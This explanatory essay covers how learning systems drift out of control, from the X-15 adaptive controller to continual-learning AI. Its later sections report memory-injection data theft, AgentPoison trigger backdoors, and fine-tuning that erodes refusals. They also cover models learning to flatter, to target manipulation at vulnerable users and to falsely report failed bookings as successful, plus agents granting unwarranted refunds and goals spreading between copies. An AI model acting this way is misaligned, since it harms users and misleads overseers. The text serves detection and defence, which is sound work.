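To isolate the controller's part, the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spinning dive with the gains oscillating. The model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. In this account, the fault changed the aircraft so much that no gain the controller could set was adequate.

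They then replaced the controller with a modern one that accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. When a surface reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the error this causes and adapts only to the rest, which avoids the old system's mistake. The new controller recovered from the same fault. Dydek and his colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with it, but one simulated fault can't establish that. They also designed it knowing how the old one had failed, and no controller would have tested the probe or read the warning lights. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

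Fixed-gain control systems also caused unexpected problems. On one flight, the X-15's ordinary fixed-gain system made the tail vibrate at its natural frequency, a problem that appeared only after years of design work. Unlike fixed gains, the gains in an adaptive system can move into a dangerous range during the flight, after engineers have checked them.

### How a sensible rule can drive itself unstable

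Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the weakness went beyond one aircraft. They studied the standard adaptive methods of the day, some of which had mathematical proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the designer's equations described the whole machine, but real machines also have fast vibrations and small delays that the equations leave out. With these present, an ordinary disturbance could make the gain grow without limit.

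Suppose a controller levels a lift car with the floor by repeatedly measuring the gap and moving the car by k times that amount. After each move, the gap is 1 − k times what it was, so any k between 0 and 2 will close it. With k at 1.2, a gap of 10 mm becomes −2 mm, then 0.4 mm, then −0.08 mm.

Now suppose the sensor's reading arrives one step late, which the designer has overlooked. The new gap is the current gap minus k times the previous one, and the safe range shrinks to values of k below 1:

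| Correction | Gap with no delay, k = 1.2 (mm) | Gap with a delay, k = 1.2 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −0.003 | 19.1 |

A fixed k of 0.5 works in both cases, so the designer might never discover the delay. Suppose instead the controller learns k, adding 0.01 times the square of the measured gap after every correction, because a persistent gap suggests that the corrections are too weak. If the building shakes the sensor at random by about a millimetre, the measured gap never settles at zero. The controller therefore keeps strengthening its corrections in response to the shaking, and k climbs from 0.5 past 1 within about fifty corrections. The lift levels well until then, and no part has broken when it stops doing so.

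The result upset people who worked on adaptive control. When the journal printed Rohrs and colleagues' paper in 1985, it added an editor's note about the years of discussion the result had caused and a commentary by Karl Åström, another leading researcher. Later work supplied a remedy that applies well beyond aircraft, which is to set limits that the learned settings cannot cross. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that such limits keep the whole system's signals bounded for a certain class of overlooked effects, and demonstrates this on Rohrs's example. For the lift, capping k at 0.8 would be enough.

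This update is bounded and backed by a proof. The proof still requires some knowledge of what the designer left out, since someone who had never heard of the delay would consider a ceiling of 1.5 equally cautious. No comparable proof exists for large neural networks, so their designers have to find safe limits by testing.

### Wiener's warning

Adams's aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, which left little time to work out the cause. Seven years earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had worried about this kind of delay in human understanding.

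Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute the common belief that a machine can only return what people have put into it. He started with game-playing machines. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to such things as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. Its opponent soon notices how rigid it is. A more advanced machine stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games, and changes its weights to those that would have fitted the winning games best. A trick that used to beat it may then fail. (Predictable behaviour is a weakness in front of an opponent, as anyone who writes spam filters knows.)

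Wiener, who had Samuel's checkers program in mind, noted that such machines could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that they escape from their maker's "completely effective control". He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any part of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might need longer to do so than the machine needs to act, so their criticism could come too late to matter.

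An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his nerves no longer signal where his legs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

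Wiener also argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help them, and subservient, but that they cannot have both completely. He thought many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman masters. He expected the same difficulty with machines as they became more capable.

### Samuel's refutation, and what survives

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* four months later, in a letter he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote. He did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he described Wiener's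 later fears as almost paranoid and largely unjustified.

Samuel was right about where the program's play came from. He wrote the learning procedure, and that procedure and the games the program played determined every weight. But this does not make the weights predictable. Someone who uses a calculator to multiply two twelve-digit numbers determines the answer without knowing it. If Samuel had known the best weights in advance, he would have entered them himself instead of having the program learn them. His argument bears on who is responsible for a machine, but it does not refute Wiener's point about foresight.

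Wiener's point about late understanding still holds, but it applies to fixed systems as well as learning ones. The bottle factory follows a fixed instruction, and its owner is in trouble because nobody looked at the warehouse for six months. The danger depends on how much harm a system can do before someone notices and stops it, and a fixed program trading shares can do a lot of harm in a minute. Learning adds to the danger when it changes what the supervisor should look for. A supervisor who knows how a machine normally behaves will spot an odd move at once, but may miss it if that behavior changed the night before.

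The claim about subservience is the weakest as Wiener stated it, because few owners need complete obedience or complete intelligence. A better version separates predicting a machine's actions from predicting the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people can't predict each move of a chess program that plays much better than they do, since they would then play equally well, but they can predict that it will beat them. So an owner who insists on knowing every action in advance gives up the benefit of a machine that knows more than she does. She can still keep limits on the result, such as a maximum sum it may spend. In the assistance games described earlier, an intelligent machine can also have a reason to defer to people, at least while it is unsure what they want.

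Samuel's 1981 verdict came from twenty years in which computers mostly stored and processed information. Samuel himself noted that Wiener, in an earlier and more optimistic paper, had thought computers could not do these tasks. If Wiener could be wrong about what computers would do, the uneventful years before 1981 were poor evidence about machines not yet built.

### What an update does to test results

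Turing wrote in his 1950 paper that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A teacher in that position relies on tests, and the results hold only as long as the machine stays much the same.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it meets. The chance that it passes n tests in a row, each chosen at random from those inputs, is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

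(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 0.1% of inputs.

That figure belongs to the version that sat the tests. Suppose each later update changes the system's behaviour on at most a share ε of inputs. In the worst case, every changed answer is a failure and no two updates touch the same inputs. After k updates the bound is then:

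3/n + kε

With ε at 0.01%, which is one input in 10,000, the bound grows like this:

| Updates since the tests | Bound after 3,000 tests | Bound after 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 30 | 0.40% | 0.31% |
| 100 | 1.10% | 1.01% |
| 365 | 3.75% | 3.66% |

After thirty updates, the bound is four times what it was at release. A system that updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer could, would reach thirty updates in just over six days. Running ten times as many tests before release would hardly help by then, because most of the uncertainty comes from the updates. The money would be better spent on testing the system again after it has been updated.

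The true failure rate may well be falling throughout, since updates are meant to correct mistakes. The formula gives the strongest guarantee that the old tests still support, and without a limit on ε they guarantee nothing. Keeping changes to the weights small does not limit ε. When Fan and colleagues added noise to eight rows of a single matrix, their model's accuracy fell to zero.

A designer therefore has to measure ε from what the system does. She can run the tested version and the latest one on the same inputs and count the differences. By the same rule of 3/n, 30,000 inputs without a difference would show that the two versions disagree on at most 0.01% of cases. That sounds like more work than the original 3,000 tests, but a computer can compare two lift assignments or two loan decisions without a person judging either. It is also better to compare the latest version with the tested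 one directly than to add up thirty separate updates. The bound is then 0.1% + 0.01%, or 0.11%, however many updates came in between. (Each of the two figures has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, so confidence in their sum is about 90%.)

In practice, some answers will differ if the system has learned anything. If 60 of the 30,000 answers differ, people can check those 60 by hand. The comparison is harder with a language model, which may word the same answer in several ways, so the designer has to compare something definite, such as whether the agent issued a refund or deleted a file.

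An update might also change every answer by a tiny amount. The share of changed inputs is then 100%, which makes the formula useless even though the system may be safe. For a system that estimates a temperature or a boarding time, it is more useful to limit how much any answer can change than how many answers change.

### Frozen models can surprise people too

The formula also assumes that the system keeps receiving the same mix of inputs as in the tests. Freezing a model keeps the number of updates at zero, but the mix of inputs can still change.

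Suppose that 30 of the lift controller's 3,000 tests involved passengers in wheelchairs, who need more time to board, and that it passed them all. For these passengers alone, n is 30, so the bound on failures is about 10%. This hardly matters while they make one call in a hundred. But if a clinic opens in the building and they start making one call in five, the controller could fail on about 2% of all calls, twenty times the tested bound, even though its weights haven't changed.

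In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it gave the sick patient the higher risk score about 93% of the time on new images from the same hospitals, but only about 82% of the time on images from a third. Networks of this kind could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other, they could use the source of an image to help predict illness, which didn't work elsewhere. The network's behaviour was fixed throughout, but that did not ensure equally good results at a new hospital.

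A frozen model's behaviour is predictable only in the sense that someone can run it to see what it does, and its outcomes are predictable only while its surroundings resemble the test conditions. If the surroundings change over time, a designer has to weigh the uncertainty from updating the model against the uncertainty from leaving it unchanged.

### When the provider swaps the model

People who rent a frozen model can also be surprised when its owner replaces it. In a July 2023 paper, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked whether certain numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had been complaining that the model was getting worse, and they took the paper as proof.

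Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that every number in the test was prime. In their own trials, the March version answered "prime" for almost any number and the June version answered "not prime", so neither could identify primes and only the usual answer had changed. Much of the code had failed simply because the June version put formatting marks around it, which a web page would hide but a compiler would reject. Chen and his colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

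The two sides agreed that the model's behaviour had changed, but disagreed about whether its abilities had declined. For many customers, the change alone was enough to cause problems. If a company's product passed GPT-4's output straight to a compiler, it broke in June because of the marks around the code, even if the code itself was better than before.

In 2023, OpenAI already gave programmers some protection from unexpected changes. They could request GPT-4 by its general name, which moved to a newer version from time to time, or by a dated name, which stayed on one version. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell fixed versions to programmers and announce when they will withdraw them. People who use the chatbots directly have had less control over which version they get. When OpenAI replaced several older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored one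 of them, GPT-4o, for paying customers within days.

A fixed version keeps the same weights, but other things can still change its answers. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in the software that runs its Claude models had made some responses worse for several weeks, though the models had not changed. Providers also retire fixed versions, usually when they need the computers for something newer. A company that builds on a fixed version should keep its test inputs and the answers it accepted, then rerun the tests both on a schedule and on the day the replacement arrives.

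## How learning in use goes wrong and how it shows

Rerunning saved tests catches only the faults someone thought to test for. A system that learns in use can pass every test while picking up bad habits from its users or losing good ones its makers assumed were permanent.

### Learning from approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

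OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score each answer for such things as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. (This was periodic retraining. A system that updated itself every night from the same ratings would give people fewer chances to step in.)

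A slight preference among users is enough to cause this. Suppose users approve of 55% of flattering replies and 50% of plain ones, and each update multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If 10% of replies flatter at the start, the odds are 1 to 9, and after n updates they are:

odds = (1/9) × e^(0.05n)

| Updates | Share of replies that flatter | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
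| 0 | 10% | 50.5% |
| 20 | 23% | 51.2% |
| 40 | 45% | 52.3% |
| 60 | 69% | 53.5% |
| 80 | 86% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 94% | 54.7% |

No single update raises the share by more than about 1.3 percentage points, so each increase is easy to miss. Approval rises throughout, which looks like progress.

A second reward signal can prevent this. If it penalises flattery enough to subtract 0.08 from the exponent, the net effect of each update is −0.03 and flattery slowly disappears. But if the engineers add other signals and this one loses half its influence, it subtracts only 0.04, so the net effect becomes +0.01 and flattery starts to spread, although nobody decided to reward it more. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation.

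Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. But the behavioural tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model, realised its mistake by Sunday 27 April, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about a day.

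To detect flattery, an operator needs a measure that users' ratings don't influence, because the system has learned to win users' approval. For example, she could have each version judge the same business plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a rival's. If the gap between the two verdicts widens from version to version, the system is learning to flatter.

### Hostile teachers

Some users deliberately teach a system to behave badly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users organised to send it racist and abusive messages, it began producing its own, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours. Many of the worst messages came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so it isn't clear how much of the abuse it had learned. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but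 had overlooked this one. Its similar chatbot XiaoIce already had a good record with some 40 million users in China, which shows that success with friendly users is weak evidence of how a system will handle hostile ones.

Attackers can target the memory of newer systems. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memories when a user asked the chatbot to read it. The instruction carried over into new conversations, so reading it once could affect every later session. It made the Mac version of the app send the contents of those conversations to Rehberger's server. OpenAI then closed the route by which the data left.

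A planted memory can also stay hidden until the attacker needs it. In AgentPoison, an attack Zhaorun Chen and colleagues described in 2024, the poisoned entries surface only when a request contains a chosen trigger phrase. With less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. It lowered the agents' ordinary performance by 1% or less, so an operator who watched only that performance would see almost no sign of the attack.

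Training on hostile data can also build harmful behavior into a model's weights. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied a service in which a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and a customer then uploads data for further training. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model goes along with. When 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, the rate was between 76.7% and 86.9%, depending on what the rest of the data trained the model to do.

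One of the defences tested keeps the model's internal activity close to that of the original while it learns. With 10% harmful examples mixed into mathematics problems, it held the attack success rate to 2.7%, but with 20% the rate rose to 55.6%. An engineer who had tested only the weaker attack would have greatly overestimated the protection this defence gives.

An operator can often recognize hostile lessons by their source. Many similar lessons from new accounts in a short time are suspicious, as is a memory entry that contains an order when it should state a fact. For example, "Always copy invoices to this address" deserves more scrutiny than "invoices go out on Fridays".

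### Learners that change their users

Users can also unintentionally teach a system badly if it has first changed what they want or how they behave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that alter their own future inputs. For instance, a news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning what its readers like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such changes aren't always bad. A collision warning that works also changes its later inputs, because it prevents crashes it would otherwise have observed.

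One small test is meant to distinguish a program that improves by predicting better from one that improves by making its targets easier to predict. At each step, the program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step.

Suppose each number has a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A program can lower this to about 1.25 by always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number. Its error on that number rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on the second falls to zero because its predictions make the second number predictable.

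An ordinary learner passed the test because each training step depends only on the current errors, and the odd prediction just adds 0.25 to those. Krueger and colleagues then trained several learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This method, population-based training, compares learners after their earlier predictions have had time to affect the second number, so it favours those that have made the number stop varying. Many learners now failed, although the measure of success had not changed.

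In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people's interests, so it doesn't measure how strongly they do so in real life. It does show that adding a layer of selection can make a harmless learning rule harmful. A product team adds such a layer when it runs two versions for a month and keeps the one with more clicks, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

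One remedy is to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation. A more practical safeguard is to keep a comparison group of users on a fixed version. If the learning version's predictions improve every month for its own users but don't improve for the comparison group, it may be changing its users.

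Language models trained on user ratings can learn worse things than flattery. In the experiments of Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, other language models played the users. The team started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and collected its conversations with the simulated users. They trained it on the conversations that had earned a clear thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version. The conversations covered four kinds of use:

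| Use | Why the rating misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through personal problems | The user wants encouragement for a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking tickets | The user can't see that the booking has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | A user who goes ahead enjoys it at first and then rates the model higher | To leave out the dangers |
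| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers admit the third setting is unrealistic, and it would be unfair to assume that most people reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use.

In another version of the first setting, only 2% of users gave harmful encouragement a good rating. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of missing such a group (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and overall averages hardly change.

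Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When the researchers let the models write out private reasoning, much of it justified whatever the training had rewarded, so reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable check either.

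Simulated users are easier to fool than real ones, or at least are fooled in different ways, and the model was small. But the finding about the 2% doesn't depend on most users being gullible. An operator can look for this fault directly by giving the system the same request from people with different backgrounds. If the system gives a lonely user and a confident one opposite advice about quitting their medication, the operator has found the fault without waiting for it to show up in an average.

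### Safety training that wears off

A system can also lose its good behaviour while learning something harmless. Alssum and colleagues repeated their experiment with no harmful examples in the customer's data. Their safety-trained model, a version of LLaMA2-7B, complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 mathematics problems and 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples, but only 6.2% after 5,000 film reviews.

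The researchers explain this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Here the old skill is refusal, which mathematics problems don't call for. Replay again worked best overall. The researchers mixed in stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data, and penalised the model for moving away from the safe version's output on them. This kept the attack success rate below 1% for all three tasks, while the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights, left the attack success rate at 44.8% after mathematics training.

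A less visible drawback of replay is that models refuse more requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. In the runs with 10% harmful data, models protected by replay refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of such harmless requests, compared with about 1% for unprotected models. An operator should therefore count wrong refusals as well as failures to refuse harmful requests.

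Some harmless examples do much more damage than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how strongly each training example would pull on the model's weights, which is the length of its gradient. From 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they chose 3,000 in three different ways, trained on each selection, and compared the attack success rates:

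| Model | Before training | Strongest pull | Random choice | Middling pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the strongest effect on the model tended to have very short answers. Safety-trained chatbots usually answer at length, so learning to give a one-word answer changes them a lot. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples push the model back towards the way it wrote before its safety training. They found some evidence for this in the direction of the gradients, though the correlations were modest.

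Some designs learn most from whatever surprises them, as the memory module in Google's Titans does. If surprising examples also tend to produce strong gradients, these designs may learn most from the examples that do the most harm to their safety training. Training on only some of the examples can reduce the harm. Over four successive tasks, keeping only the fifth of examples with the most moderate gradients lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA-3.1. Choosing the examples took 51% more computation, and both models still ended up far less safe than they had started.

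The decline may come with little warning. Bach and colleagues rely on earlier research which found that a model's safety often holds until its weights have moved a certain distance, then collapses suddenly. So a refusal rate that has held steady for ten updates is weak evidence that it will hold after the eleventh. The operator should test the system with the same set of harmful requests after every update and respond to even a small fall in the refusal rate.

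### When the weights stay frozen

Leaving the weights alone avoids this kind of forgetting, but a frozen model's notes can have a similar effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it found. They then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

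A single event can cause the damage. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and learned from the high rating it received that refunds please people. The cause is clear enough, but the size of the collapse is uncertain because each test had only ten questions.

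In 40 further cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading models memories of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned. In more than 60% of the cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, even though it was wrong for the new case. They never did this without the memories. For example, a medical assistant with a record of success at calming people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the cases to bring out this fault, so it may be much rarer in ordinary work.

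The fault can also lie in an agent's tools and procedures. An automatic search for a better way to write programs produced a procedure that makes three attempts and chooses the best. With this procedure, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, which for a malicious request could be the most complete malware. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, but this figure measures careless programming rather than a decline over time.

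Simple fixes restored some of the lost refusals. With a prompt to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, the coding agent refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the 99.4% it refused without notes.

Keeping lessons in text is not enough to make a system safe. An operator who tests the model without its memory will miss faults that come from the stored lessons, so she has to test the whole system with a copy of its current memory. Such a test is hard to arrange before release because it needs a realistic substitute for the months of connected experience that a working agent builds up.

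### Could the goals change too?

All these failures change how a system behaves. Some AI safety researchers expect that learning in use could also change what an agent is trying to achieve, and they have proposed three ways this might happen. The evidence for these varies widely.

One way learning in use can go wrong is that the agent learns from tasks the developer did not select. A company can remove tasks that reward cheating before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad conduct. People who bill by the hour can grow careless about how they count hours, and an agent doing the same work might too. Experiments support part of this concern, since they show that a narrow bad lesson can spread widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20%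 of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. But Betley's team chose the bad examples on purpose and didn't follow an agent through months of real work.

Learning in use can also go wrong through reflection. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematisation" for the process by which an agent comes to see its values as cases of a simpler, broader one. Suppose a service agent has instructions to answer quickly, apologise for delays and tell customers the truth about their orders. It might conclude that all three exist to keep customers happy, and then start telling comforting lies about delivery dates. An agent that keeps notes can save such a conclusion and build on it.

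The claim that agents will question their main goals rests on argument, and researchers disagree about it. Those who doubt it point out that an agent can work out how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing. Those who expect it reply that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, and that agents could extend this habit to their main goals. Such reflection can also improve an agent's values, as it sometimes improves people's, so preventing it altogether might be a mistake.

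Goals could also spread between copies through shared memory or shared weight updates. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety, argues that values that include a wish to influence the future spread more easily, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Suppose a note in shared memory carries such values, and each copy that adopts them passes the note to 1.5 others on average before someone deletes it. One note then leads to about 58 new adoptions in the tenth round (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58). If quicker deletion lowers the average to 0.8, the note dies out.

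The evidence for this is anecdotal so far. Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters that persuaded users to paste their defining prompts into new chats and post them online. With a shared memory, users would not need to do the copying. Keeping notes as text has a drawback here, because an agent can copy a text file much more easily than it can copy a model's weights.

The danger in all three cases is greatest when the agent's updates have no limits and people can't read them. If the agent keeps readable notes, an operator can look for entries about the agent's own aims, which notes about the job would rarely need to include. She can also check whether the same unexplained preference appears in copies that do unrelated work.

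The researchers who raise these risks also expect benefits from continual learning. If an agent keeps its memory in plain language, supervisors can read it along with the agent's actions and reasoning. Developers could train the agent to correct a mistake soon after it appears, and that correction may last better than one made by adding another line of instructions. However, a method that teaches skills well may not teach good values equally well. An agent that remembers what it did last month can also explain it better, if it is honest. Agents that learn on the job might also speed up safety research.

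### Early signs and first responses

Most of these signs are trends, which a test of one version can't show. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) make this point about robots that learn after delivery in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*. They propose tracking how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what is lost during each change, and how much safety declines. They found no benchmark designed to do this for such robots, and existing safeguards do not explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical abilities. An operator will probably have to create her own checks, and the following table lists some starting points.

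| Failure | Early sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a poor signal | Approval rises while testers grow uneasy or an independent measure gets worse | Stop training on the signal and restore the earlier version |
| Hostile teachers | Many similar lessons from a few new sources, or memory entries that give orders | Block the sources and remove what they taught |
| Feedback loop | Results improve for live users but not for a comparison group, or advice depends on how vulnerable the user seems | Move the affected users to a fixed version |
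| Erosion of safety training | The system refuses fewer of a fixed set of harmful requests | Halt updates, go back to the last version that passed, and add safety examples before training again |
| Harmful lessons outside the weights | The bare model passes a test that the whole system fails | Switch off the memory and new tools, then restore them piece by piece to find the cause |
| Change of goals | Notes about the agent's own aims, or the same odd preference in several copies | Stop the copies sharing, and save the notes for study before deleting them |

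## How competition pushes designers towards systems that keep learning

An operator who finds one of these failures usually has to halt updates or go back to an earlier version. Her product then stops improving for a while, and a rival's may keep improving. Fear of falling behind can lead a company to choose continual learning even where its environment changes too slowly to require it. How justified that fear is depends on how much a lead in data is worth and how long it lasts.

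### From use to data and back to use

Suppose two companies sell lift controllers. The one with more buildings records more journeys, trains a better controller on them and so wins more buildings, which supply more journeys. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this loop data-enabled learning. Companies have always learned from their customers, but they took months or years to change a product using surveys and focus groups, whereas an online service can improve while people are still using it.

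As Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?*, the loop produces a lasting lead only if what a product learns from one customer makes it better for others. A thermostat that learns one family's bedtime doesn't become more useful to the family next door. Its records make the first family less likely to switch brands, but they don't help the maker win new customers.

For a company to keep its lead, more data also has to keep improving its product. A thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, so a newcomer soon catches up, and Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now faces strong competition. By contrast, a driver-assistance system needs far more driving data to get from 90% to 99.99% accuracy than to reach 90%, and the final gains are worth the most because lives depend on them.

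A lead is also fragile if rivals can buy similar data or copy the improvement. Dozens of spam-filter companies can get user data cheaply, whereas TikTok's records of what its users like have no good substitute. Even a huge archive may lack the data a particular product needs. The start-up x.ai built a software agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder pointed out that Google, which looked like a dangerous competitor because of all its calendars and mail, had no examples of people negotiating with a software agent and would have had to collect them from scratch.

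Drift is the best reason for a system to keep learning, but it also makes old records useless sooner, which shortens the lead of the company that holds them.

### When a newcomer with no data can win

In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, an incumbent and an entrant compete over infinitely many periods. Each firm's product has a standalone value, s, plus a value from learning, f(N), where N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market. In each period, all customers choose the firm with the better offer. A firm may therefore sell below cost now to gain data that will improve its product later.

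What matters is the average value of a firm's learning if it served everyone from now on, with later periods counting for less:

A = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ f(N + j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period from now. The entrant wins if its s + A is at least as large as the incumbent's.

Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds $10 to the value of its product in every period. The entrant has no data but has a better learning method, which would add nothing in its first period, $7 in its second and $14 in each later period. With δ at 0.9, the entrant's average is 0.1 × 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 14, or $11.97. If the two products are otherwise equal, the entrant wins, and it makes up for its poor start with a low price. With δ at 0.5, its average is only $5.25, and the incumbent keeps the market unless the entrant's product is at least $4.75 better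 in other ways.

If the entrant's method were no better than the incumbent's and added $0, $5 and then $10, its average with δ at 0.9 would be $8.55. The incumbent's whole stock of data would then give it a lead of $1.45, which is a real advantage but one that a better product could overcome.

Entry is easier for newcomers in the model than in reality. In the model, everyone knows how fast each firm will learn, and the entrant can always afford its early losses, whereas an actual start-up has to persuade investors to pay for them.

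Incumbents are harder to displace when their product learns both from all its users and about each one. Customers then want to join whichever firm they expect others to join, because leaving later would mean losing a service that has learned about them. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though switching to Bing is free. But they conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those that keep people on the same telephone system, and less likely to lock customers in.

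### What search engines gain from more data

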